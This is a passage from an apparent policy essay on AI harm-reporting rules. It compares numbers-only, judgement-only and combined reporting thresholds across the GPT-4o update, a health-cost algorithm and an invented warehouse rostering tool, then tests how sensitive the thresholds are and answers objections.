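In the third case, which is invented, a warehouse company with 100 shift workers buys an AI tool that draws up rosters. The vendor has tuned the tool to fill as many shifts as possible. For six months, the company uses it for 50 workers chosen at random, while a manager still writes rosters for the other 50. The tool fills more shifts than the manager. In a survey at the end, 9 of the 50 workers on the tool's rosters report sleeping badly because of their shifts, compared with 5 of the other 50.

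The harm is mild, but it is 80% more common than at baseline, has lasted longer than 28 days and affects an extra 8% of the group, so it passes all three tests. But the evidence is very weak, because the 95% interval runs from about 6 points better to 22 points worse and the case depends on four people.

A sensible rule wouldn't require this employer to investigate. The employer could rebut the presumption on grounds of imprecision, as long as it passes its survey results to the vendor. If 500 similar employers do the same, the vendor can compare 25,000 workers in each group and measure the difference to within about 0.6 points. If the difference is still 8 points, the vendor has to report a gap that affects 2,000 people. If it is 1 point, the gap fails the population test and nobody has to report it.

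### The three cases under three rules

The numbers-only rule in the table uses the same figures without the rebuttal or the override. The judgement-only rule requires a company to report whatever it decides would be important to the people affected.

| Case | Numbers only | Judgement only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No report on the five-day release. OpenAI might report the March version by 28 September 2025, if it had surveyed users | OpenAI, probably after 27 April 2025, on the strength of users' complaints | OpenAI logs its testers' doubts before release and probably sends a notice by 30 April, based on complaints and its own review |
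| Health-cost algorithm | The vendor, by 31 March 2014, based on patients' records | Probably nobody until the researchers contacted the vendor | The vendor, by 31 March 2014, based on patients' records. The report becomes public six months later unless the vendor closes the gap |
| Small employer | The employer, within 90 days of its survey, based on four extra people | Probably nobody | The employer sends its data to the vendor, which reports if the pooled results confirm the gap |

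The judgement-only rule works worst for the health-cost algorithm, because the vendor had no reason to doubt a system that predicted costs accurately. The rule might have led to a report on GPT-4o, but the people making the judgement had just decided that good test results outweighed their colleagues' doubts. A judgement-only rule written for investors, such as the AI incident item that Strauss and colleagues propose, would not have applied to OpenAI, which was private.

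The combined rule's advantage over the numbers-only rule is smaller than it may look in the table. Both rules lead to the same report on the health-cost algorithm at the same time. The combined rule spares the employer a pointless report, and it gives the regulator earlier notice about GPT-4o if OpenAI reads the override cautiously.

### Which results survive a change in the figures

A drafter can vary the figures in a rule to see which outcomes change, much as Gomez and colleagues varied the details of their incidents.

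| Change to the numeric screen | GPT-4o update | Health-cost algorithm | Small employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of 3 days instead of 28 | The five-day release passes on duration, but the result depends on harm nobody measured | Still presumed reportable | Still presumed reportable |
| Duration of one year | Neither version passes | Still presumed reportable | Not presumed reportable |
| Total of 100,000 weighted person-years instead of 10,000 | The March version would need about 300,000 mildly harmed people | Passes only on the share of Black patients, or if the harm counts as serious | Still presumed reportable, because of the share |
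| Share of 10% instead of 5% | No change | Still presumed reportable, because of the total | Not presumed reportable |
| No separate tests for groups | No change | Not presumed reportable, unless the measure takes account of need | No change |

The result for the health-cost algorithm is the most robust. It holds under large changes to every figure, and depends mainly on whether the rule measures illness and tests groups rather than on the thresholds. A small change in the data would have altered the employer's result. If two fewer workers on the tool's rosters had slept badly, the difference would have been 4 points, too small to raise a presumption. For GPT-4o, no choice of figures gives a confident answer, because there was no outcome measurement to compare them with.

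Anyone who drafts figures after reading about these cases can choose figures that fit them. A regulator should therefore test its draft on cases it didn't use to set the figures, including plenty of systems that caused no harm. GPT-4o and the health-cost algorithm both became known because something was wrong, so testing on them can't show how often the screen would produce a false report.

### Objections

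One objection is that the rule is too complicated. It has five steps, two weights and a population test with three figures, and a company has to understand them all before it knows what the rule requires of it. Banks have already interpreted the wording of DORA's six criteria differently. Some of this complexity is unavoidable, because a single number can't cover both a chatbot with 500 million users and a warehouse with 100 workers. But the drafter can spare small organisations most of it. The employer in the example only has to run a survey and send the results to its vendor.

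The weights are harder to set. Gomez and colleagues admit that numerical severity levels treat very different harms as comparable, and that countable harms such as deaths and property damage fit thresholds more easily than diffuse ones. A missed appointment is easy to weigh against a hospital admission, but few people could say how many nights of poor sleep equal a year of emotional dependence on a chatbot. If the regulator can't defend a weight for a harm, it would do better to leave that harm out of the screen and require an annual statement of how common it is.

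Companies will also complain that they have to do the work twice, first calculating the figures and then arguing about them. But in the model at the start of this section, only 585 of 10,000 deployments cross the loose trigger, and about 400 of those lead to a rebuttal. At $5,000 each, the rebuttals would cost $2 million, or $200 per deployment averaged over all 10,000. Measuring the outcome would almost certainly cost more, and a rule without rebuttals would need the same measurements. A company could also skip the rebuttal and report, as it can under the health-data rule. Companies have a fairer complaint about duplication with other laws, since a vendor of medical AI may already owe a trend report on the same facts under Article 88. The regulator should accept a copy of that report.

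The most serious objection is that people tend to start treating a presumption as a fixed line, as software developers did when they copied the four-fifths rule. Watkins, McKenna and Chen examined seven products that test AI systems for bias, and six of them suggested an 80% threshold. One free toolkit described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", and another applied it to several other measures, such as the false positive rate. Microsoft deliberately suggested no threshold in its toolkit, but one data scientist who used it looked for a figure, found 80% in a rival product and adopted that.

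The same could easily happen here, with vendors selling dashboards that show green for any gap below 10,000 weighted person-years and managers no longer asking about those gaps. An overworked regulator might accept every rebuttal or none, which would reduce the combined rule to one of the simpler ones. If the regulator published the share of rebuttals it accepts and the cases in which it required a report below the line, others could see such a habit. The health-data rule offers little guidance on how often companies would rebut successfully, because organisations keep their risk assessments in their own files.

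The law could also make the figures expire after three years unless the regulator renews them with evidence. By then the regulator would have a few thousand logged gaps, including many below the reporting threshold, and could use them to check whether 10,000 was close to the right figure.
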